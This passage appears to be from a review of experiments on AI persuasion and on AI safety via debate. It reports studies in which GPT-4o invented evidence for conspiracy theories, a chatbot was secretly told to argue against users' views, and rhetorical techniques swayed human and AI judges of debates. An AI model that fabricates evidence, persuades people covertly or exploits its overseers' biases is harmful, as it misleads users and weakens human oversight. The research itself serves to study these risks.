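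In the other test, which used all the conditions, the researchers controlled for the total number of claims and found no evidence that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one on voters, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The errors look more like a by-product of the number of claims. A model that has to keep producing evidence may run out of well-established facts and turn to claims that only sound right.

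If so, telling an AI to be truthful may not be enough to prevent errors. Nature Asia (2025) quotes Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn in a commentary on the voter study that AI can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". Costello, Pelrine and colleagues later tested a stricter rule that limited a persuader to accurate claims.

### AI against expert persuaders

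If the number of factual claims matters, an AI should beat people who argue well but type slowly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several AI models with human persuaders in written conversations about ten UK policies. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The best performers could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

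| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI replied in less than a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned also fell, by almost twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt.

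Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The number of words was a weaker predictor. Confident wording does not seem to explain the AI's advantage, because the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did.

These comparisons still don't isolate the number of claims, because the limits on the AI also changed the length and speed of its replies. Coaching raised the debaters' output by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive, which fits the theory poorly. The debaters may have made better use of each claim, or of something other than claims.

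In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. For this task, the researchers told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7p.

Most of the change in political attitudes had faded five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effects on donations were no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

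### Weighing the claims or counting them

The conversations with persuaders had a median length of 14 minutes. At 37 claims per conversation, a participant would meet a new one roughly every 23 seconds, while also reading the rest of the text and writing replies. Few people could check claims at that rate. Participants may still have considered what each claim would imply if true, and changed their minds because the reasons seemed good. Or they may have noticed only that the other side had a lot to say, and taken that as a sign that its case was strong. Petty and colleagues raised the same problem in 1981 about experiments that varied the number of arguments.

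Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot settle the matter. They also raise the possibility that a long list of claims persuades because it is more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. In that case, most of the claims would have no effect on any given reader, but the AI would need to make many of them because it could not predict which one would work.

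The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up", and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' failure to detect falsehoods shows that they lacked the means to check the claims. It doesn't show that they were responding to the number of claims rather than their content, because a careful reader who cannot check a statistic will also respond to a plausible false one as if it were true.

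Under the unimodel, both the content of the claims and their number can serve as evidence, but the distinction matters for accuracy. The number is informative only if a speaker with a good case can produce more claims than a speaker with a bad one. That may be roughly true of people, who run out of things to say. But a language model can produce 25 claims for a tax cut and 25 against it, in which case the number has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should not persuade anyone.

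An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the number of claims and their strength independently. For example, an AI could argue for a higher minimum wage using either five or 25 true claims. Strong claims would describe what happened to jobs and poverty after earlier increases. Weak claims would be just as specific but barely relevant, such as the year each country introduced a minimum wage. People who weigh the claims should be persuaded much more by 25 strong claims than by 25 weak ones, and little more by 25 weak claims than by five. People who count the claims should be persuaded more by 25 than by five, whether the claims are strong or weak.

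The researchers would have to judge the claims' strength by an independent standard, because choosing claims that a test audience found persuasive would raise O'Keefe's objection again. They would also have to add neutral text to the shorter lists to keep the length the same. To test whether people are waiting for one convincing argument, they could find out beforehand which five claims each participant considers most relevant, and see whether those five persuade them as well as all 25.

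The nearest existing test is a version of the conspiracy dialogue in which Costello and colleagues told the AI to keep its replies short. Claims of all kinds fell from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, this should have made the dialogue about 2.6 points less effective. Instead, the estimated effect was 2.7 points larger, with a margin of error from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. The AI may have kept its best evidence and dropped the rest, which would support the idea that people weigh the evidence rather than count the claims. But the 0.3 figure was estimated from opinions on policy, using a different way of counting claims, so it may not apply to conspiracy theories.

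Obermaier and Koch's experiments also suggest that readers don't simply count reasons, since adding weak reasons to a strong one made the articles less persuasive. But their readers saw only a few short reasons and could easily recognise the trivial ones. Someone reading dozens of technical claims may not be able to do that.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In the earlier experiments on political opinions, researchers paid people to discuss an assigned subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose the subject themselves. They built their own chatbot and, after four weeks of ordinary use, randomly divided 3,160 American voters into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income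 (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, only just distinguishable from zero, and the effect of the open conversation was 0.36.

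One reason is that users rarely gave the chatbot an opening. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. The researchers had tried to prompt more discussion of economics, and stepped up these efforts partway through. But rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who did receive the covert arguments. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

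The covert arguments were also shorter. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained conversation full of information, which fits Hackenburg's results. Velez and colleagues also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some participants had heard the covert arguments weeks before the final survey. The gap between 1 point and 21 therefore reflects differences in exposure, length and timing as well as secrecy.

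An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a balanced view or, without disclosing it, a more favourable one. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

A company could try to increase the effect by having its chatbot bring up politics more often or argue at greater length, but users might object. Even with the restrained instructions, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

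## 2026: AI arguing for false conspiracy theories

In the 2024 dialogues that reduced conspiracy beliefs, the AI argued only against the theories. Most of the effect disappeared when Costello and colleagues later stopped the AI from using evidence, but people might respond just as strongly to false evidence. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having an AI argue both for and against conspiracy theories. The paper appeared in January with three experiments. A July revision, retitled *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans in total and slightly changes a few figures.

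### Why the participants were unsure

To compare AI arguments for and against conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues looked for people who neither believed nor rejected a theory. Believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides their opinion of the theory. If the AI had argued believers out of a theory and sceptics into one, any difference in the results could have come from the people rather than the arguments.

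Each participant described a conspiracy theory that they could imagine being either true or false, and gave reasons for both belief and doubt. A language model screened out people who had clearly made up their minds. The rest rated the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75, so a typical participant had about as much room to raise their rating as to lower it. The researchers randomly assigned these people to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it, which made the two groups alike on average. In the first two experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence for either side.

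The design assumes that the conspiracy theories are false. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some conspiracy theories are true, and they treat the theories in their experiments as a stand-in for claims with little support. Some participants chose theories about the origin of COVID-19, on which experts still disagree. If some of the theories the AI argued against were true, the experiments understated any persuasive advantage of arguing for the truth.

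### Equal effects in both directions

Study 1 had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. Given the margin of error, arguing against the theories could have been anywhere from about four points less persuasive than arguing for them to about one point more.

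One participant began at 49 on the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The AI told this person about classified documents and said that independent laboratories had found barium, aluminium and strontium in the air. By the end, the participant had reached 99 and was calling on people to stand up to those in power.

The relative effects of arguing for and against a conspiracy theory varied by topic. On the assassination of President Kennedy, the most common of the topics reported, arguing for the theory raised belief by about 14 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by about the same amount. On COVID-19, the rise was 20.5 points and the fall was 17.5. On the theory that the 11 September attacks were an inside job, the fall was larger, at 26 points compared with a rise of 19, but only 43 people chose that topic. The conversations also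 changed belief in conspiracy theories that the AI had not mentioned, raising it in one group and lowering it in the other.

Study 2 repeated the experiment on 814 people with the standard GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the model without safeguards. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against one. Again, the difference between the sizes of the two effects could be due to chance.

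Neither of these two experiments had a control group that talked to the AI about an unrelated subject. Some of the change may therefore come from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, which would make both effects look larger than they were. A general drift in ratings would distort the comparison between the two effects more, because it would enlarge one and shrink the other.

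### False arguments that people rated higher

After the conversation, participants in Study 1 rated the AI's arguments from 1 (extremely weak) to 5 (extremely strong). The arguments for conspiracy theories averaged 4.11 and those against them 3.84. Participants also thought the AI arguing for the theory gave them more new information (6.15 out of 10, compared with 5.14) and was more collaborative. They considered the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more when the AI had argued for the conspiracy theory. The same differences appeared in Study 2.

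The gap in argument ratings is small, but it favours the arguments for the conspiracy theories, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people can recognise the better case. Petty and Cacioppo chose "strong" arguments by asking a test audience. A researcher who did the same here might have ended up with more arguments for the conspiracy theories than against them.

Costello and colleagues suggest that the AI arguing against a theory seemed more adversarial because participants had picked a theory they found partly credible. However, participants also had doubts about the theory, and the AI arguing for it challenged those doubts. Novelty may explain the ratings better, since participants may already have known the official account of an event but could not have heard an invented laboratory result before.

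### Where the truth did better

Although the average effects were similar, very large changes in belief were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. In Study 1, belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of this group, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for their theory. Arguments for a theory more often produced small shifts, as if they had persuaded people that it might have some merit. Costello and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the results. The scale may also explain part of it, since the group that heard the case against began at about 55 on average and so had slightly more room to fall than to rise. The revised paper reports another advantage for the truth in what participants said they would post on social media.

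The false beliefs were also easy to correct. Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then learned that the AI might have misled them. They talked to a second AI that had read the first conversation and rebutted its false claims one by one. In Study 1, their belief was then 5.8 points lower than before the experiment, and in Study 2 it was 3.2 points lower. Corrections usually achieve less because of the continued influence effect, in which a false claim still affects people's thinking after they read a correction.

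The false arguments may still have had some effect after the correction. In Study 1, people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, about twice as far as those who first heard the case for it and then the correction. The correction also had advantages that real corrections often lack. It came immediately and answered exactly what the person had heard, and the researchers themselves had announced that some of the earlier claims were false. The researchers did not test whether an AI using false evidence could reverse the effect of an accurate conversation, so the result does not show that accurate arguments are especially good at undoing earlier persuasion.

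### Restricting the AI to accurate claims

In Study 3, which had 818 participants, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Belief rose by only 4.8 points when the AI argued for a theory, about a third of the rise in Study 1. Its arguments against theories remained nearly as effective as before.

To check whether the AI had followed its instructions, another AI model with web search scored 95,705 claims from the three experiments for accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100. The table gives the average scores next to the changes in belief.

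| Experiment | Rise in belief, AI arguing for | Fall in belief, AI arguing against | Accuracy, arguing for | Accuracy, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| 2: standard model | 11.9 | 12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| 3: accurate claims only | 4.8 | 11.2 | 90 | 91 |

In the first two experiments, the AI was less accurate when it promoted a conspiracy theory. In Study 1, 19.7% of its claims for the theories scored below 40 for accuracy, compared with 10.0% of its claims against them. A model with permission to lie therefore sometimes used inaccurate claims even when it argued against a false theory. The restriction nearly eliminated the difference in accuracy.

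The restriction worked partly because the AI did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The researchers read 60 of them and found that the AI often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Without the 15%, the average rise works out at about 8 points, compared with 11.9 in Study 2, so these conversations account for nearly half of the drop between the two experiments. When Costello and colleagues compared only theories that the AI would argue both for and against, the case against was still more persuasive, by 3.2 points.

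An AI can also mislead people without saying anything false, which psychologists call paltering. For example, it could truthfully report that a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that Kennedy had probably died as the result of a conspiracy, but leave out that the committee relied heavily on a sound recording that a panel of scientists rejected as evidence three years later. A fact-checker who examines one claim at a time would miss the omission.

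Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose in the quarter of conspiracy-promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3. The Study 1 increase was almost the same as the average for all conspiracy-promoting conversations in that study, which suggests that the AI did not need false claims to be persuasive. However, accuracy was not randomly assigned, and theories that an AI can support with accurate claims may be more plausible to begin with. The instruction to be truthful may also have made the AI more cautious in general, leading it to add qualifications and context that weakened its case even when it kept arguing.

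The restriction works only if the model can identify false claims. GPT-4o evidently could in many cases, since it made far fewer of them once the researchers instructed it to stop. The same instruction would have little effect on false claims that a model can't identify as false. Somebody who wants to spread a conspiracy theory also has no reason to give the instruction. Costello and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, not as a defence against determined misuse.

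### Models that refuse

In Study 4, which compared different models, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 refused the kind of requests to argue for conspiracy theories that GPT-4o had accepted. This makes the newer model safer to use, but refusals are not evidence of a truth advantage, because they leave readers with no false argument to judge. If a model refused half of such requests, the average effect of asking it to promote conspiracy theories would shrink even if the arguments it did make were just as persuasive. To learn how readers respond to false arguments, researchers have to look at the conversations in which the model complied and check that these were not mainly about the most plausible theories, as Costello and colleagues did in Study 3.

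### Does knowledge protect people?

Choosing unsure participants made the comparison fair, but these may be the people least able to tell a true argument from a false one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Its participants first chose between two answers to each question and said how confident they were. They then discussed some of the questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong.

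Jones and colleagues pooled four experiments and found that the truth advantage depended on how confident people had been in their own answers. When people were 50% confident, the AI was only about one percentage point more likely to persuade them if it was right than if it was wrong. When they were 90% confident, the gap was about 17 points. On this scale, 0% means a pure guess, so 50% confidence means thinking there is a 75% chance of being right. Costello and colleagues kept only people who had rated their theory between 25 and 75, which is within the range where Jones and colleagues found almost no advantage.

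Confidence protected people mainly when they had the right answer. The AI persuaded an estimated 82% of people who were 50% confident in the right answer, but 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among people who had the wrong answer, the estimates were 83% and 77%. Confident people who were right probably knew something they could use to counter the AI's argument.

The advantage also depended on hearing reasons. In one experiment, some participants saw only a statement of which answer was correct, with no argument, and they accepted false statements about as often as true ones. A conversation can expose a bad argument. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. When the AI had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Like the puzzles that Trouche and colleagues used, this question contains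 all the information needed to answer it, which is true of few conspiracy theories.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz of trivia, optical illusions and forecasts. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answers and fell by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong ones. At first glance, this suggests that the model was more persuasive when arguing for falsehoods.

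However, people answering alone were right far more often than wrong, which left more room to mislead them than to correct them. The 12.2 points amount to about 41% of their errors, while the 15.1 points amount to about 22% of their correct answers. By this measure, arguing for the truth was more effective, as Jones and colleagues' results would predict for people who already knew many of the answers. Costello and colleagues avoided this problem by studying people who started near the middle of the scale, but these people had less knowledge to draw on.

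Confident wording may have helped the AI in the quiz. Of the features of Claude's style, its use of words such as "completely" and "totally" was the most clearly linked to its lead over human persuaders. However, Liu and colleagues did not vary the wording, and they warn that it may be a proxy for something else.

The two studies give conflicting evidence on whether people learn to discount an AI that argues for falsehoods. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success rate for right answers did not reliably decline. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row talked 48% of people out of a correct answer they were very sure of, compared with 38% for an AI that had been right every time, a difference that could be due to chance. The unreliable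 AI became less persuasive than the reliable one only when participants learned the right answer after each conversation. It then succeeded with 21% of people, compared with 67% for the reliable AI. People who discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot seldom get such feedback.

### Conversations with only one side

In all these experiments, only the participant could object to the AI. Costello and colleagues had chosen people who were undecided about a conspiracy theory, and many probably knew little about it. The person who heard about barium in the air could have asked which laboratories had found it, but an AI allowed to lie could have invented some. A second AI arguing the other side might have pointed out that no such findings existed, or supplied the part of the Kennedy story that the first AI had left out.

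The experiments therefore show that unsure people who hear a skilful case for only one side cannot be relied on to resist it when it is false. They did not test how people would respond to two AIs that argued opposite sides and could answer each other. The correction was the closest they came, but it followed the argument, carried the researchers' authority, and met no defence of the conspiracy theory. Khan and colleagues found that choosing more persuasive arguments made judges less accurate when they heard a single adviser but more accurate when they heard two opponents. Truth may therefore still have an advantage in debate, even though true and false cases were equally persuasive in one-sided conversations.

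The truth is also hard to separate from what the model would say if nobody had told it which side to take. Jones and colleagues point out that the two coincided for the AI in their experiments, and they mostly coincide for conspiracy theories too. An AI may argue better for a conclusion that its training already favours. If so, part of any truth advantage would disappear on questions where training had led the model to the wrong answer. Results for the human persuaders in one of Jones and colleagues' experiments are somewhat reassuring. When these persuaders argued for the right answer, they did about as well if they had originally got the question wrong (57%) as if they had got it right (55%).

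## 2025 to 2026: Do rhetoric and prior beliefs decide AI debates?

A debater can object to an opponent's weak argument, but the objection helps only if the judge gives it more weight than how each side presents its case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four short detective stories about a missing quarterback, necklace, briefcase and school trophy.

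In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers chose the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had found most suspicious. Both AIs had to keep to the story's facts. Each of the 369 human judges read one debate, without seeing the story, and earned a bonus for picking the culprit.

In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers had an AI rewrite one side's arguments using one of four techniques: anchoring (returning repeatedly to an early fact), logical fallacies, technical jargon or extra length. They did this as often for the true side as for the false side. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

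| Technique | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Only about 75 people judged each technique, and none of the four had a statistically significant effect by itself. The individual results matter because some of the techniques also change an argument's content. A fallacy changes the reasoning, and the longer versions included an additional reason. Jargon is the most direct test of delivery, and its effect could be due to chance.

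The researchers also filtered the rewritten debates, keeping each one only if at least one of six AI judges switched to the side using the technique and none switched away. The 8.6 points therefore come from rewrites that had already worked on an AI judge. A speaker who used jargon or length without such a test might gain less. However, an AI in training would also keep whatever had worked on its judge, so the selection resembles the situation that worries safety researchers.

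The researchers left the opponent's text unchanged when they rewrote the other side, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or put the jargon into plain words, as it might have in a real debate. The experiment therefore did not test how well such replies protect judges.

### Judges who did little better than guessing

Judges picked the culprit only about 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The techniques helped the true side as often as the false one, so they did not lower average accuracy. The more basic problem is that the truth had almost no advantage even in the debates without any technique, where judges were right 37 times out of 72.

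Judges' accuracy ranged from 29% on the story of the missing briefcase to 72% on the missing quarterback. In the necklace story, the culprit wore high heels, which leave dents in thick carpet, while the innocent suspect wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Among judges who explained their verdict, 29 of the 34 who relied mainly on physical evidence such as the dents were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. Many of the others thought the pockets gave the innocent man somewhere to hide the necklace. Both clues came from the story, so these judges erred by choosing the weaker clue rather than by being swayed by rhetorical style.

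Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is much larger than the effect of any technique, but speaking order may not be the cause. The true side always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and always second in the other two, which may have been harder to judge. Running each story in both orders would separate the two explanations.

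Only 30% of judges correctly named the side that had used a technique, and 11% identified the technique. Those who named the right side had voted for it less often than the other judges had (48% against 63%). Recognising a technique may have helped them resist it, but the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Judges who had judged or taken part in debates before were no more accurate.

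### What the shift would do to accuracy

Liu and colleagues analysed the verdicts with a logistic model. It uses the logarithm of the odds, so that separate influences can be added together:

log-odds of choosing a side = log-odds without techniques + 0.366 if that side uses one − 0.366 if its opponent does

Adding 0.366 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 1.44. If judges are right 60% of the time when neither side uses a technique, the odds of a right verdict are 1.5.

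- **Only the false side uses a technique:** the odds fall to 1.5 / 1.44, or 1.04, and accuracy falls to about 51%.
- **Only the true side uses one:** the odds rise to 1.5 × 1.44, or 2.16, and accuracy rises to about 68%.
- **Both sides use one:** the two effects cancel, and accuracy stays at 60%.

The judges in effect treated a technique as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.44, but a technique that either side can use equally well should not change their judgment.

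No debate in the experiment had techniques on both sides, so the cancelling is an untested assumption of the model. The techniques would not cancel if one side had more of them available. For example, an honest debater can write at length or use jargon, but it cannot use a fallacy without giving the judge a bad reason.

The model also assumes that a technique helps the first speaker as much as the second, but the raw figures give little support for this. The first speaker won 71% of the debates without techniques, 67% of those in which it used one and 50% of those in which its opponent did. Half the gap between 67% and 50% gives the 8.6-point shift. Compared with the debates without techniques, however, only second speakers gained from using one. The 71% comes from only 72 people and may be too high by chance. Until a larger experiment is done, the fall to 51% is better supported than the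 rise to 68%.

### Judges who begin with a false belief

The judges of the detective stories knew nothing about the cases beforehand, but a supervisor will often already have an opinion. Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct a wrong opinion. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about.

A participant might first choose between two general statements, that people have or have not managed to build aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The participant then chose between two specific statements that fitted those views: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it paid for research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements for three rounds, and the participant chose again.

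The researchers analysed answers from 507 people across five experiments. In the basic debate, with 92 judges, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where 80 judges questioned a single AI that argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debates seem to have helped judges move towards the truth. Of the 54 judges who had been wrong, 19 changed their answer, compared with four of the 38 who had been right. If they had just been guessing again, they would have abandoned right answers about as readily as wrong ones. Some of the rise after debate could still be regression to the mean, because the judges started below the 50% that guessing would give, and no group answered twice without a debate.

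Still, only 53 of the 92 judges were right in the end, which is not reliably better than guessing between two answers. The questions were unfamiliar and the false statements plausible, but a supervisor who is wrong 42% of the time is a weak safeguard.

The evidence that debate did better than consultancy is also weaker than it first appears. An improvement in one group and none in the other does not establish that the groups differ, and the direct comparison in the main text is between two versions of debate. The difference in final scores (57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy) could be due to chance. The changes in accuracy differ more, by about 19 points, but the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve, partly because a smaller share of its members held the right general belief (47 of 92, against 48 of 80).

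Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate and consultancy directly. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims such as whether home-made cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued from scientific sources, either against a copy of itself (debate) or alone (consultancy). Participants gave the right answer 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy, a reliable difference. However, the 896 sessions came from only 68 people, a small sample for conclusions about how either group thinks.

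The table shows accuracy before and after each procedure.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues: right general belief | 62% → 70% | 60% → 58% |
| Carro and colleagues: wrong general belief | 20% → 44% | 38% → 34% |
| Rahman and colleagues: mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Rahman and colleagues: sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise gains of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, which are the final gaps between debate and consultancy. The smaller gap could be due to chance. Debate improved both groups by about seven points. The gap is wide for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy made them less accurate. When they had the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% kept their answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics.

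The two groups in the COVID-19 experiment were almost equally accurate at the start, at 64% and 62%. Their opposed beliefs about the pandemic therefore had little effect on their answers to these claims, and there was little prejudice for debate to correct. Carro's judges are a harder test, because those with the wrong general belief started 42 points behind those with the right one. Debate reduced the influence of prior beliefs, narrowing the gap to 26 points, but most of the judges who began with the wrong general belief still ended with the wrong answer.

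### Prior beliefs about the AI

Judges may also have beliefs about the system they are judging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that a supervisor who knows an AI is highly capable may assume its answer is right and look for reasons to agree. Consultancy tests this danger poorly because its adviser is wrong half the time by design. In practice, a judge who always defers to a good system will score as well as the system does, so a procedure for supervising it has to score better than deference alone.

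In one study, researchers told 192 people that an AI was correct most of the time but not always, and chose questions on which it was right 75% of the time. Half the participants read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it, while the others only talked to it. The arguments gave no overall advantage, but they made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, seemingly because hearing the other side made them less likely to defer to it.

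In Recchia and colleagues' second study, people could check the AI's answers online. After checking, they were more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. These people probably succeeded partly by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the AI on the rest. If so, the advantage will shrink as AI systems come to know everything their supervisors do.

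### Confidence and voting

If confident judges are right more often, a supervisor can act on their verdicts and send the doubtful cases elsewhere. Carro and colleagues found some evidence that they are. In their pooled data, 61% of answers given after the debates were right, rising to 75% when judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. The drawback is that judges were this confident in only 28% of their answers.

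In the detective debates, judges' confidence was not a good guide to their accuracy. Those who rated their confidence at one of the top two points on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time. People judging claims about science may have had some relevant knowledge, which would make them both more confident and more accurate, whereas the detective judges had only the debate to go on. An audience's confidence, like a speaker's, is a useful cue only when it is based on knowledge.

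The outcome also depends on the procedure. In Carro's experiment, consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 without improving accuracy, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges had a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. This score is the average squared error of their stated probabilities, so lower is better. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

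Another way to improve on a single judge is to let several vote. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least two of them are right is:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same formula gives 35%, so the majority is less accurate than a single judge.

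Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident votes, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%, the best result in the study. But the groups existed only in the analysis, and the gains depended heavily on what their members had believed beforehand. The majority vote was right in 83% of the groups where most members had begun with the right general belief, and in only 42% of the others. Majority voting may therefore not correct a misconception that most of a panel shares.

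Discussing the debate in small groups did not make people more accurate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A person who suspects that America banned supersonic flights cannot prove it to a group that has read the same debate, whereas someone who has solved one of Trouche and colleagues' logic puzzles can show the group why the answer is right.

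### When the judge is also an AI

Training AI systems on verdicts from other AI systems would be much cheaper than using verdicts from people. Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with a range of AI judges, all since overtaken by newer models, and the results varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models probably knew the facts from their training, so a debate could add little to what they knew and had more chances to mislead them than to correct them.

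The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a right or wrong general belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the right belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the wrong one. This resembles biased assimilation, but the model may partly have been following instructions, since the researchers told it both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise that view if it met strong reasons.

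Larger panels of AI judges were not reliably more accurate than smaller ones. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during discussion. In panels made up of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave in more often than a lone judge with the wrong one (26% against 18% in panels of three without forced consensus). In panels of different models, lone judges gave in more often when they were wrong, and discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven from 58% to 64%. Judges in the mixed panels also had instructions to play people of different backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of roles caused these results.

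AI judges may also defer to a cue despite having good evidence against it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave AI judges a false note from a supposed authority, along with tools to check another AI's work. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, even though they had gathered evidence that settled the question.

### Debaters that argue against their own beliefs

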